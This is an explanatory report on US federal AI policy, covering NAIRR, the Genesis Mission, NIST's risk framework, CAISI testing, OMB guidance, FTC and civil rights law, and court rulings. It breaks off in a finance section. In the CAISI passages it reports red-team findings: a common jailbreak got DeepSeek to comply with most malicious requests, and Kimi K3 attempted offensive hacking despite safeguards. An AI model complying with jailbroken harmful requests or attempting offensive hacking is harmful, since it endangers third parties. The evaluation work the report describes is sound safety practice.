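Congress was more cautious about NAIRR, and the Act required a task force to decide first whether it was feasible and advisable. NAIRR was meant to give researchers and students at any university computing power, data sets prepared for AI, software and technical help through one system.

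The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations, and was chaired by the heads of OSTP and NSF or their deputies. Its plan had to cover ownership, governance, security, privacy and civil rights, as well as the obstacles that keep researchers from using government data. In January 2023 the task force recommended going ahead, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years, and then dissolved as the law required.

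Congress did not provide that sum. NSF instead launched a pilot in January 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits contributing computing time, data, models and training. The pilot has since supported several hundred projects. In September 2025 NSF invited proposals for an operations center to run the resource more permanently.

A pilot built from contributions can start quickly, but partners can withdraw, so a researcher planning a four-year project cannot be sure that the computers will still be available in the third year. A law would make the program itself more secure. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to write NAIRR into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, warned that as computing needs grew,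 advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies".

Obernolte is right about the imbalance, but NAIRR would not remove it. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in a single fiscal year. The task force's six-year budget for NAIRR is about 3 percent of that. No university will train a frontier model on NAIRR, but many useful projects need far less computing power, including tests of released models, studies of how smaller models work, and models for a particular science. NAIRR is better judged by whether it lets universities do such research when they could not otherwise afford it.

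The unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties support the idea, but NAIRR will still need yearly appropriations even if Congress passes the bill.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department builds the program's central platform. According to *White House Orders AI for Science*, the platform is meant to give agencies, laboratories and companies access to government data so they can train scientific AI models and build agents that carry out research tasks. Some of this work would happen in robotic laboratories. A model might propose a new material, a robot would make and test it, and the model would use the result to choose the next experiment.

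Much of this resembles the work the Act already assigns to the Energy Department, including shared supercomputers, large scientific data sets and AI for simulations, but the Mission is bigger and focuses more on specific goals. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 22, 2026) lists 18 "challenges" and more than 15 participating agencies. In one challenge, the Department of Veterans Affairs will use health records, genetic data and the Energy Department's supercomputers to detect disease earlier. In another, NASA and the Energy Department will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of space data. Others concern childhood cancer, the power grid and the design of nuclear weapon components.

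The Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in the first round, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. That article describes the $5 billion as funding for those projects, but the White House says the agencies are contributing data sets and research facilities as well as research awards and future funding opportunities. Some of the $5 billion may therefore be the value of things the government already owns. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) separately announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners in the Mission's consortium.

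### Does AI money make up for cuts elsewhere?

On the day of the announcement, OSTP director Michael Kratsios told the House Science Committee that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the Genesis money will come from NSF, NASA and other existing agencies. Lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and about large gaps between planned and actual allocations for 2026. Kratsios did not know the details, but said NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded.

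Supporters of the Mission argue that AI will make research far more productive. The White House has set a goal of doubling the country's research output, and Energy Under Secretary Darío Gil said the new teams would demonstrate faster ways of working. If they succeed, a smaller budget could produce more science than a larger one does now. Sharing data and computers would also save agencies from building their own.

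Critics worry about the research that loses money in the meantime, and as a matter of accounting they have the better case. If NSF moves $100 million from ordinary grants to Genesis awards, AI research gains $100 million but total science funding stays the same. If NSF's budget also falls by $50 million, science has $50 million less, however large the AI program is. Only new appropriations or outside contributions could offset that cut, and the partners' $800 million is small beside the federal research budget.

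The productivity argument could still prove right, but the first projects were selected only in July 2026, and no results yet show whether a dollar buys more research through Genesis than through an ordinary grant. Fields with large, well-organized data sets, such as materials science and genetics, will likely benefit first. A historian of science or a field biologist who loses a grant gets little from a supercomputer. AI models also have to be trained on new measurements, which ordinary grants often pay for.

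The dispute also concerns a rule proposed by OMB that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, decide which applications receive federal money. Kovac reports that thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios defends the change as a way to fund bolder ideas and says that NSF's awards will still depend on merit. The Act requires peer review for the AI Research Institutes, and an OMB rule cannot repeal that requirement. But the Act leaves the final decision on each award to the head of the agency, who is usually a political appointee.

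## How do voluntary federal AI standards work?

NIST writes guidance on AI and tests AI models, but it cannot make anyone follow the guidance or hand over a model. Its main product is the AI Risk Management Framework, a method for finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. Each organization that uses it decides how much risk to accept. The guidance can still affect companies when contracts, state laws or courts use it as a standard. NIST's testing center, CAISI, has evaluated dozens of advanced models under voluntary agreements, but administration officials told it in June 2026 to pause its public reports.

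### What the Act requires of NIST

NIST's duties are in section 5301 of the Act, now section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. NIST had to:

- work with other agencies, companies and outside groups on a voluntary risk framework by January 1, 2023, and update it periodically;
- write guidance by January 1, 2022, on how companies, federally funded research centers and agencies could share data voluntarily;
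- develop best practices by the same date for documenting training data, including its origin, its authorized uses and which populations it leaves out;
- take part in developing technical standards for AI.

NIST is also allowed, but not required, to fund research on measurement, produce data sets and support an AI Research Institute. In 2022 Congress authorized it to set up testbeds, controlled settings for studying how AI systems fail or how attackers break them.

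Private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write most technical standards. Experts from companies, governments and universities negotiate each text until they broadly agree. A standard might specify how to document a model or test it for bias. NIST takes part in these negotiations but does not control the outcome.

Congress also required the risk framework to include case studies, follow international standards where appropriate, avoid requiring any particular product, and define trustworthiness in a way that covers properties "common across all sectors". The framework has few numbers partly because a document that has to suit a hospital, a bank and a carmaker can't contain many specific limits.

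### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the framework on January 26, 2023, about three weeks after the deadline. It describes a trustworthy AI system as having seven traits:

- **Valid and reliable:** it does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions.
- **Safe:** it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them.
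- **Accountable and transparent:** people can find out how it works and who answers for it.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** it protects personal information.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** its errors and benefits do not fall unjustly on particular groups.

These traits can conflict. For example, removing personal details from training data protects privacy but can make a model less accurate for small groups of people. NIST does not rank the traits and expects users to weigh them and record their reasons.

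The practical part of the framework has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern covers an organization's general policies and responsibilities for AI. The other three apply to a particular system. Map identifies the system's purpose and possible harms, Measure tests for those harms, and Manage covers how to respond to the results. An organization can use as much of the framework as it likes. NIST does not certify organizations for following it, but a company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

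### A hospital buys a triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads an emergency patient's symptoms, vital signs and history, and scores the case from 1 (treat now) to 5 (can wait).

Under Govern, the hospital decides who may approve clinical AI and who can switch it off, and names them in a written policy. Since it is buying the tool from a vendor, it also drafts a contract term requiring the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

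Under Map, staff write down that the tool is for advising nurses on adult patients, not for replacing nurses or scoring children. They list the ways it could do harm, such as giving a 4 to someone with a heart attack, and record where the training data came from. They must also set and document the hospital's risk tolerance. They might decide that the tool may not miss more critically ill patients than nurses do now. NIST supplies no figure, and its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

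Under Measure, the hospital runs the tool on past visits, including those of 1,000 patients who turned out to be critically ill. Nurses had rated 60 of them as able to wait. The tool makes that mistake with 40, so it meets the hospital's limit. But among the 100 of these patients who needed an interpreter, the tool misses 12, while the nurses missed 7. The hospital records both results and notes that 100 patients is a small sample. It also counts false alarms, because a tool that rated everyone urgent would miss no critically ill patients but would be useless for triage.

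Under Manage, the hospital decides whether to go ahead. It could reject the tool, ask the vendor to improve it, or have nurses, not the tool, assess patients who need an interpreter. On the test data, the last option would have missed 35 patients, fewer than either the nurses or the tool alone. The hospital writes down its choice, the remaining risk, a schedule for checking live results and the conditions for switching the tool off.

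Another hospital could get the same results, accept the higher miss rate for patients who need an interpreter, and still follow the framework as long as it documented the decision. The process makes the 12 patients harder to overlook, but it doesn't specify what the hospital must do for them.

### How guidance gains legal force

A buyer can write the framework into a contract. If a triage vendor promises a hospital that it will follow the framework and does not, the hospital can sue for breach of contract. Government purchasing could have the same effect on a much larger scale. In May 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bill that would require federal agencies to use the framework for their own AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). A similar bill of his failed in the previous Congress.

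Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how state legislatures point AI developers and users to the NIST framework or ISO 42001, partly because the technology changes faster than legislation. Some do so through a safe harbor, a provision that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. The guidance remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it loses one way to qualify for a legal defense.

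Courts can use the framework without any such law. In a negligence case, the issue is whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a patient's lawyer could present the framework as evidence of what a careful hospital does. The judge or jury would not have to accept it. The hospital's own records would show that it tested the tool properly, which could help its defense, but they could help the patient if they also showed that the hospital had seen the 12 missed patients and changed nothing.

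Regulators can also refer to the framework in guidance or during inspections. A company may then follow it to avoid arguments with its regulator, even though the regulator could penalize the company only for violating a law.

### Evidence of use

When NIST published the framework, the AI lawyer Andrew Burt predicted that it had a good chance of defining the standard legal approach to AI risk, according to AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023). The state laws support his prediction to some extent. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House hearing in June 2025 that NIST's AI standards were "actually pretty good" and contained many recommendations the company follows, News From The States reported.

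Testimony like Shah's shows that some companies find the guidance useful, but not that it makes their products safer. Companies that choose to follow the framework were probably more careful to begin with. A good test would compare error rates or incidents at similar organizations before and after some of them adopted it. That is difficult because organizations can adopt any part of the framework, and "using" it may mean anything from running a full testing program to having an unread policy document.

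### Later profiles and the ordered revision

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies or fields through documents called profiles. The July 2024 profile for generative AI covers 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for it.

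The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. An obvious candidate for removal is a category under the framework's Govern function on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It is unclear whether NIST has issued a revised version.

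NIST can drop references to misinformation and climate change from the framework because the Act does not mention them in connection with it. But the Act requires the framework to define "fairness" and "bias", and only Congress can remove that requirement. NIST's revisions can also change state law indirectly. The Texas safe harbor refers to the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, so a new version could change what a company must do to use that defense.

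In July 2026, NIST opened a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Private test data is useful because a model may have seen the questions in a public test during training. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft guide to attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments due by December 18.

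### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance for their developers. The institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing. He told it to concentrate on national security risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign models, and to oppose unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI continued to test US models, so its work changed less than the new name suggested.

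CAISI was renamed again after the government switched to the term "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Under the agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the model could do if a user got around them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 5, 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

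Much of what CAISI has published concerns Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also has a mandate to support US leadership in AI, so outsiders have good reason to examine its methods as well as its conclusions.

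### A difficult year for CAISI

In June 2026 administration officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources. Within weeks, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials, arguing that more published research from CAISI would help American developers of models and tests (Budd, 2026).

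The pause had at least one exception. In July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes that assessment but complains that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study these subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials a good deal of discretion.

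CAISI also lost two leaders. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has been acting head since. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials had asked the center to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that politics could influence the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money.

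Accounts of CAISI's influence differ. In July, Johnson wrote in the security news site CyberScoop that CAISI's testing was one of the White House's main ways of judging whether a new model is a step change in hacking or other abilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the administration has sidelined it. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among presidential advisers and cabinet members. Both accounts can be true, since officials may want CAISI's measurements without giving its staff a say in the decision.

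### Money and the bill to make CAISI permanent

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026. Transformer estimates CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts the UK institute's funding at eight times CAISI's, apparently without counting the loan.

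No statute establishes CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary can rename, redirect or close it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would amend the 2020 Act to establish the center by statute. Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors the NAIRR bill, introduced it on June 18 with bipartisan support, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. Committee members added work on standards for AI agents, explaining how models reach their outputs, and tracking how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves.

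The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that limits authorizations to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for CAISI. Brian Babin of Texas, chairman of the House Science Committee, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI should perhaps get more than the amendments proposed, but he did not want to endanger the bill.

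None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether H.R. 9363 has advanced since then. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Are voluntary standards enough?

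Critics argue that standards without enforcement change little. Transformer argues that neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the federal car safety agency, which crashes cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards. CAISI can test only the models that companies choose to provide, and it cannot require a company to fix the problems it finds. The triage example has the same weakness, because a hospital under pressure to cut costs can set a loose limit and still follow the framework.

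Defenders reply that voluntary work moves faster than binding rules. By the time a rule has gone through public comment and any court challenge, the models may have changed. This argument is convincing for testing, since CAISI and its UK partner reported on Kimi K3 within weeks of its release, but less so for the framework, which took two years to write. Another advantage of cooperation is that developers give CAISI models without safeguards, and they may share less with an agency that could fine them.

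But officials can also undo voluntary arrangements quickly. They paused CAISI's reports without changing a law or holding a public comment period, and companies could also end their testing agreements. H.R. 9363 would make the center harder to abolish, but it would not require developers to submit models or act on the test results. The committee took the same approach in other bills it approved that day, including one for a national database to which companies would voluntarily report AI flaws.

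Voluntary standards work best when someone other than the developer has a reason to insist on them. A hospital can refuse to buy a triage tool without test results, and its insurer may ask for them too. Someone buying a chatbot subscription has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. CAISI works mainly on risks of this second kind, where customers are least likely to demand safety.

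## How does White House policy reach the agencies that regulate?

Within the limits Congress has set, the White House steers regulators through executive orders, OMB's review of draft rules, and the President's power to appoint and fire the people who run agencies. In 2020 OMB told agencies to consider alternatives before writing new AI rules and to publish plans listing their powers over AI. Stanford researchers found plans from only five of 41 agencies. Later Presidents have changed what regulators are supposed to do about AI under largely the same statutes.

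### From statute to rule

The Labor Department, for example, would need authority from a statute to require AI-controlled warehouse robots to stop whenever a worker came within two meters. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the department set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. The law does not mention AI, but it covers dangerous machines regardless of what controls them.

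The department would draft a rule and send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews significant rules under a 1993 executive order. OIRA would examine the costs and benefits, consult other agencies, and perhaps send the draft back. The department would then publish the draft, consider public comments and go through OIRA again before issuing the final rule. Inspectors could fine warehouses that broke it. Employers could challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which could strike it down if the department had exceeded its authority or ignored important evidence.

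The National AI Initiative Act has no part in this process. The Select Committee on AI would have no vote on the robot rule, and the department could write the same rule even if Congress repealed the Act. At most, officials might borrow the Act's definition of AI or refer to NIST's guidance.

### OMB's 2020 memorandum

In a 2019 executive order, Trump directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to advise agencies on regulating AI. OMB issued the resulting memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (M-21-06), on November 17, 2020, 15 months late and six weeks before the Act became law. It applies to AI outside the federal government and is addressed to all agencies, including independent commissions. It concentrates on "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, so it offers little help with a general-purpose model that can write software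 and answer medical questions.

OMB set out ten principles. Agencies should involve the public, rely on sound science and coordinate with one another when they write rules. In deciding what a rule should contain, they should assess the risks, compare costs with benefits and leave companies room to adapt. The other four principles are goals for AI itself, which should be safe and secure, fair, transparent and trusted by the public.

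Most of these are ordinary principles for writing any regulation, but OMB's instructions for applying them are more distinctive. OMB told agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" that held AI to "an impossibly high standard", and to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. If human-driven forklifts injured ten workers per million hours and robots injured four, the Labor Department should count the difference in the robots' favor. It should also ask whether robots caused new kinds of accidents, because OMB told agencies to consider changes in the type of error as well as the number.

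OMB preferred rules that specify a result over rules that prescribe a design. A rule could require a robot to stop in time without specifying which sensor it uses. Before writing any rule, an agency had to decide that federal regulation was necessary. OMB suggested alternatives to regulation: guidance for a particular sector, pilot programs that waive existing rules, voluntary technical standards, and voluntary frameworks. It also warned agencies that rely on private standards not to let established companies use them to keep out competitors.

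This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule. That protects useful products from rules based on speculation, which matters because a badly designed rule can last for decades. But evidence of harm is scarce when a technology is new, and an agency that never requires companies to report accidents may never collect enough to justify a rule.

OMB gave agencies until May 17, 2021, to submit plans and post them online. Each plan had to list the statutes that let the agency regulate AI, the AI-related information it collected from companies, regulatory barriers that outsiders had identified, and the most important uses of AI in its field. OMB also asked for any planned rules. A full set of plans would have made it much easier to see which uses of AI no agency covered.

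### Five plans from 41 agencies

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for the plans in October and November 2022, about 18 months after the deadline. The 2019 order left the co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI to decide which agencies owed a plan, but the researchers could not obtain a list. They made their own, which included cabinet departments and 19 independent regulatory agencies. For each agency, they tried the web address that OMB had specified, searched the web and the agency's site, and checked the publications on AI.gov.

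The Energy Department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the foreign aid agency USAID had posted plans. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development had posted none, although all four have substantial regulatory powers.

The plans also varied in quality. HHS identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly, 12 priority uses, ten regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, and its public notice, *M-21-06* (2021), is a single sentence saying the department has no information to give. USAID also listed no powers or planned rules, so only three plans had much content.

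The study also covered 45 requirements from the 2019 order, a 2020 order on the government's own AI and the AI in Government Act. It confirmed that agencies had met about 27 percent of them and missed 16 percent. Public records did not show whether agencies had met the other 58 percent. This broader count is weaker evidence than the search for plans, because agencies could have met some requirements without saying so publicly. OMB had told agencies to post their plans, so an agency that kept its plan private had still not met the requirement.

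The main weakness in the five-out-of-41 figure is that the 41 may include agencies that did not owe a plan. If only 20 of them did, the compliance rate would be 25 percent instead of 12, which is still poor.

Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame a lack of staff, expertise and leadership, along with vague instructions. They also acknowledge that agencies may put less effort into policies they expect to be short-lived. This is plausible because OMB issued the memorandum two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election, and the plans were due four months into Biden's term.

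More recent research mostly concerns the government's own use of AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examines whether agencies appointed chief AI officers and published plans for managing the AI they use. According to Digital Government Hub (2026), a 2026 Brookings study found that agencies' reported uses of AI grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600. Like GAO's reviews, these studies provide little information about the regulation of private companies. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the search for regulatory plans.

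### What later policies told regulators

No later President appears to have formally withdrawn M-21-06, but newer orders and plans have largely overtaken it.

| Policy | What it told regulators to do | Direct effect on private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, October 2023 | Use existing powers against fraud, bias and privacy harms, and consider new rules | Developers of the largest models had to report safety tests, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
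| Order 14179, January 2025 | Review actions taken under Order 14110 and undo those that conflict with US leadership in AI | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI; review past FTC cases | None until an agency acts |
| Order 14365, December 2025 | Take steps against state AI laws | None |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | Design voluntary government testing of frontier models; prioritize prosecuting hackers who use AI | None; developers can choose whether to take part |
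| Renaming order, September 2026 | Call AI "super intelligence" in official documents | None |

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), "encouraged" independent agencies to act because Presidents then had limited control over them. Trump could revoke the order in a day, but that did not repeal rules that agencies had issued under their own statutes. An agency usually has to take public comment again before it can repeal a rule. Order 14179 therefore told agencies to look for individual actions to undo.

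Executive Order 14192, also from January 2025, makes any new AI rule harder to issue, although it does not mention AI. It requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. Even with good evidence for its robot rule, the Labor Department could struggle to find ten others to repeal.

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the most detailed on frontier models. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, so that organizations such as power companies can use the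 model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

The renaming order does not yet change the law's scope. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the new term covers whatever the Act already defines as AI, and that old rules, contracts and grants can keep the old name. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, with a deadline of November 28. It is unclear whether he has done so. If Congress adopted a different definition, the change could affect the scope of every law and order that uses the Act's definition.

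### The government's own AI

In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. People often mistake them for general AI regulation. According to Digital Government Hub's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, M-25-21 requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers, set up governance boards and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, broadly those that affect people's rights or safety. PolicyRisk, a policy wiki, notes that the Trump administration kept much of the Biden-era structure but put more emphasis on rapid adoption and American-made products.

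A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital that used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first would have to test the system beforehand, monitor it and keep people overseeing it. A private hospital using the same product would have no duties under either memorandum. It might still benefit, since a vendor that improves its product for a large federal customer may sell the improved version to everyone, but OMB has no power to require this.

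### Consumer protection

Some laws apply to AI in almost every industry. The broadest is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, explains in comments to the FTC that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company that falsely advertises that its chatbot is as good as a lawyer can violate Section 5 even though no law regulates chatbots as such.

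The FTC's power does not cover banks or most nonprofits, and the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It investigates after a product is on sale and has no general power to approve products in advance.

The Rytr case shows how much depends on who runs the agency. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate product reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews containing claims its users had never supplied, which could deceive shoppers. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC issued a final order barring it from selling a review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented, arguing that a tool with lawful uses was not illegal just because some customers might misuse it.

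Trump made Ferguson chairman the next month. In the AI Action Plan, the White House then told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, ending the ban, although Congress had not changed Section 5. Ferguson's objection to the case was reasonable, but a company deciding whether to build a similar product now has to guess how the next chairman will interpret the law.

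The FTC still pursues companies that lie about what their AI can do. In July 2026 it also issued a draft policy statement saying that an AI company could be deceiving customers under Section 5 if it distorted a model's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological goal. The FTC presents this as a response to Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws (FTC, 2026). A policy statement only explains how the agency intends to use its powers, so the FTC would still have to prove each case.

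The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the plan violates the First Amendment because the FTC would be deciding which viewpoints are accurate, and that it exceeds the agency's authority under Section 5. The First Amendment objection is strongest where people disagree about what the accurate answer is. The FTC would have a much easier case against a company that promised neutral answers and secretly favored its own products. Comments closed on July 31, and it is unclear whether the agency has adopted a final version.

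### Civil rights law

Civil rights laws also apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, sex, religion and other traits. Similar laws protect older workers, disabled people and people looking for housing.

AI most often raises the question of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking test harms one group much more than another. Suppose a hiring program approves 60 of every 100 male applicants and 30 of every 100 female applicants. The women could challenge the program without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer would then have to show that the program was related to the job and necessary for the business, and could still lose if it had refused to use an equally good test that harmed women less.

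In April 2025 Trump signed an order telling agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. He could not repeal the relevant part of Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they must now gather more of the evidence themselves. A rejected applicant may not know that an employer used AI, let alone have the data to compare men's results with women's, whereas a federal investigator can demand those records before anyone files a lawsuit.

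### How far agencies can stretch old laws

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended that practice, called *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still learn from an agency's expertise, and they must respect any discretion that Congress gave the agency.

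The robot rule might well survive this test. Congress told the Labor Department to set "appropriate" safety standards, and the Court named that word as one that can give an agency discretion. The department would have a much weaker case for licensing all advanced AI models on the grounds that some might control robots. Nothing in a workplace safety law suggests that Congress wanted it to oversee the whole AI industry.

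*Loper Bright* also limits deregulation and political uses of agency power. If the FTC sued a company under its proposed statement, a judge would not have to accept the agency's view of what Section 5 covers. The ruling matters less in cases such as false advertising, where the law's meaning is well settled, and courts still give agencies considerable leeway on technical facts.

### The President and independent agencies

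Congress designed the FTC and dozens of other commissions to have some independence from the President, who could remove their members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In February 2025 Trump ordered these agencies to send significant draft rules to OIRA, as ordinary departments already did. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can fire FTC commissioners at will.

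The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, and that an agency exercises this power when it writes rules for private parties or takes them to court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause, though the Court ruled only on the FTC. In a separate case that day, the Court upheld job protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and sets interest rates.

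The President can now immediately fire an FTC commissioner who refuses to follow the President's AI policy, whereas a commissioner who disagreed with Biden's could ignore his encouragement and keep the job. Supporters see this as more democratic, since voters can hold the President responsible for what agencies do. It could also make AI policy more consistent across agencies, which the Act's committees have no power to do. However, it makes policy less stable between presidencies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested in dissent that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers had it known the President would control them.

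Congress could respond by taking back some of those powers or by requiring more votes for major decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Without new legislation, regulators can apply existing bans to AI products and write rules where a statute clearly gives them room. No agency has general authority over how companies train and release frontier models. Biden tried to fill part of that gap by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defense, to require safety reports from developers. A future President could try the same, but the courts would decide for themselves whether the Act reaches that far.

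## How is AI regulated in finance?

Financial companies that use AI have the same regulators and legal duties as those that do not. Banks have detailed guidance on checking their models, but regulators loosened it in April 2026, and the revised guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A lender that refuses a loan must still give specific reasons, however complex its model is. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on predictive technology in 2023 and withdrew it in 2025.

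### Who regulates whom

In a May 2025 report on AI in finance, GAO described seven federal regulators, each responsible for certain companies or activities. The states are the main regulators of insurance.

| Business | Main regulators |
|---|---|
| Banks | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks; state agencies with either the Federal Reserve (the Fed) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for state-chartered banks |
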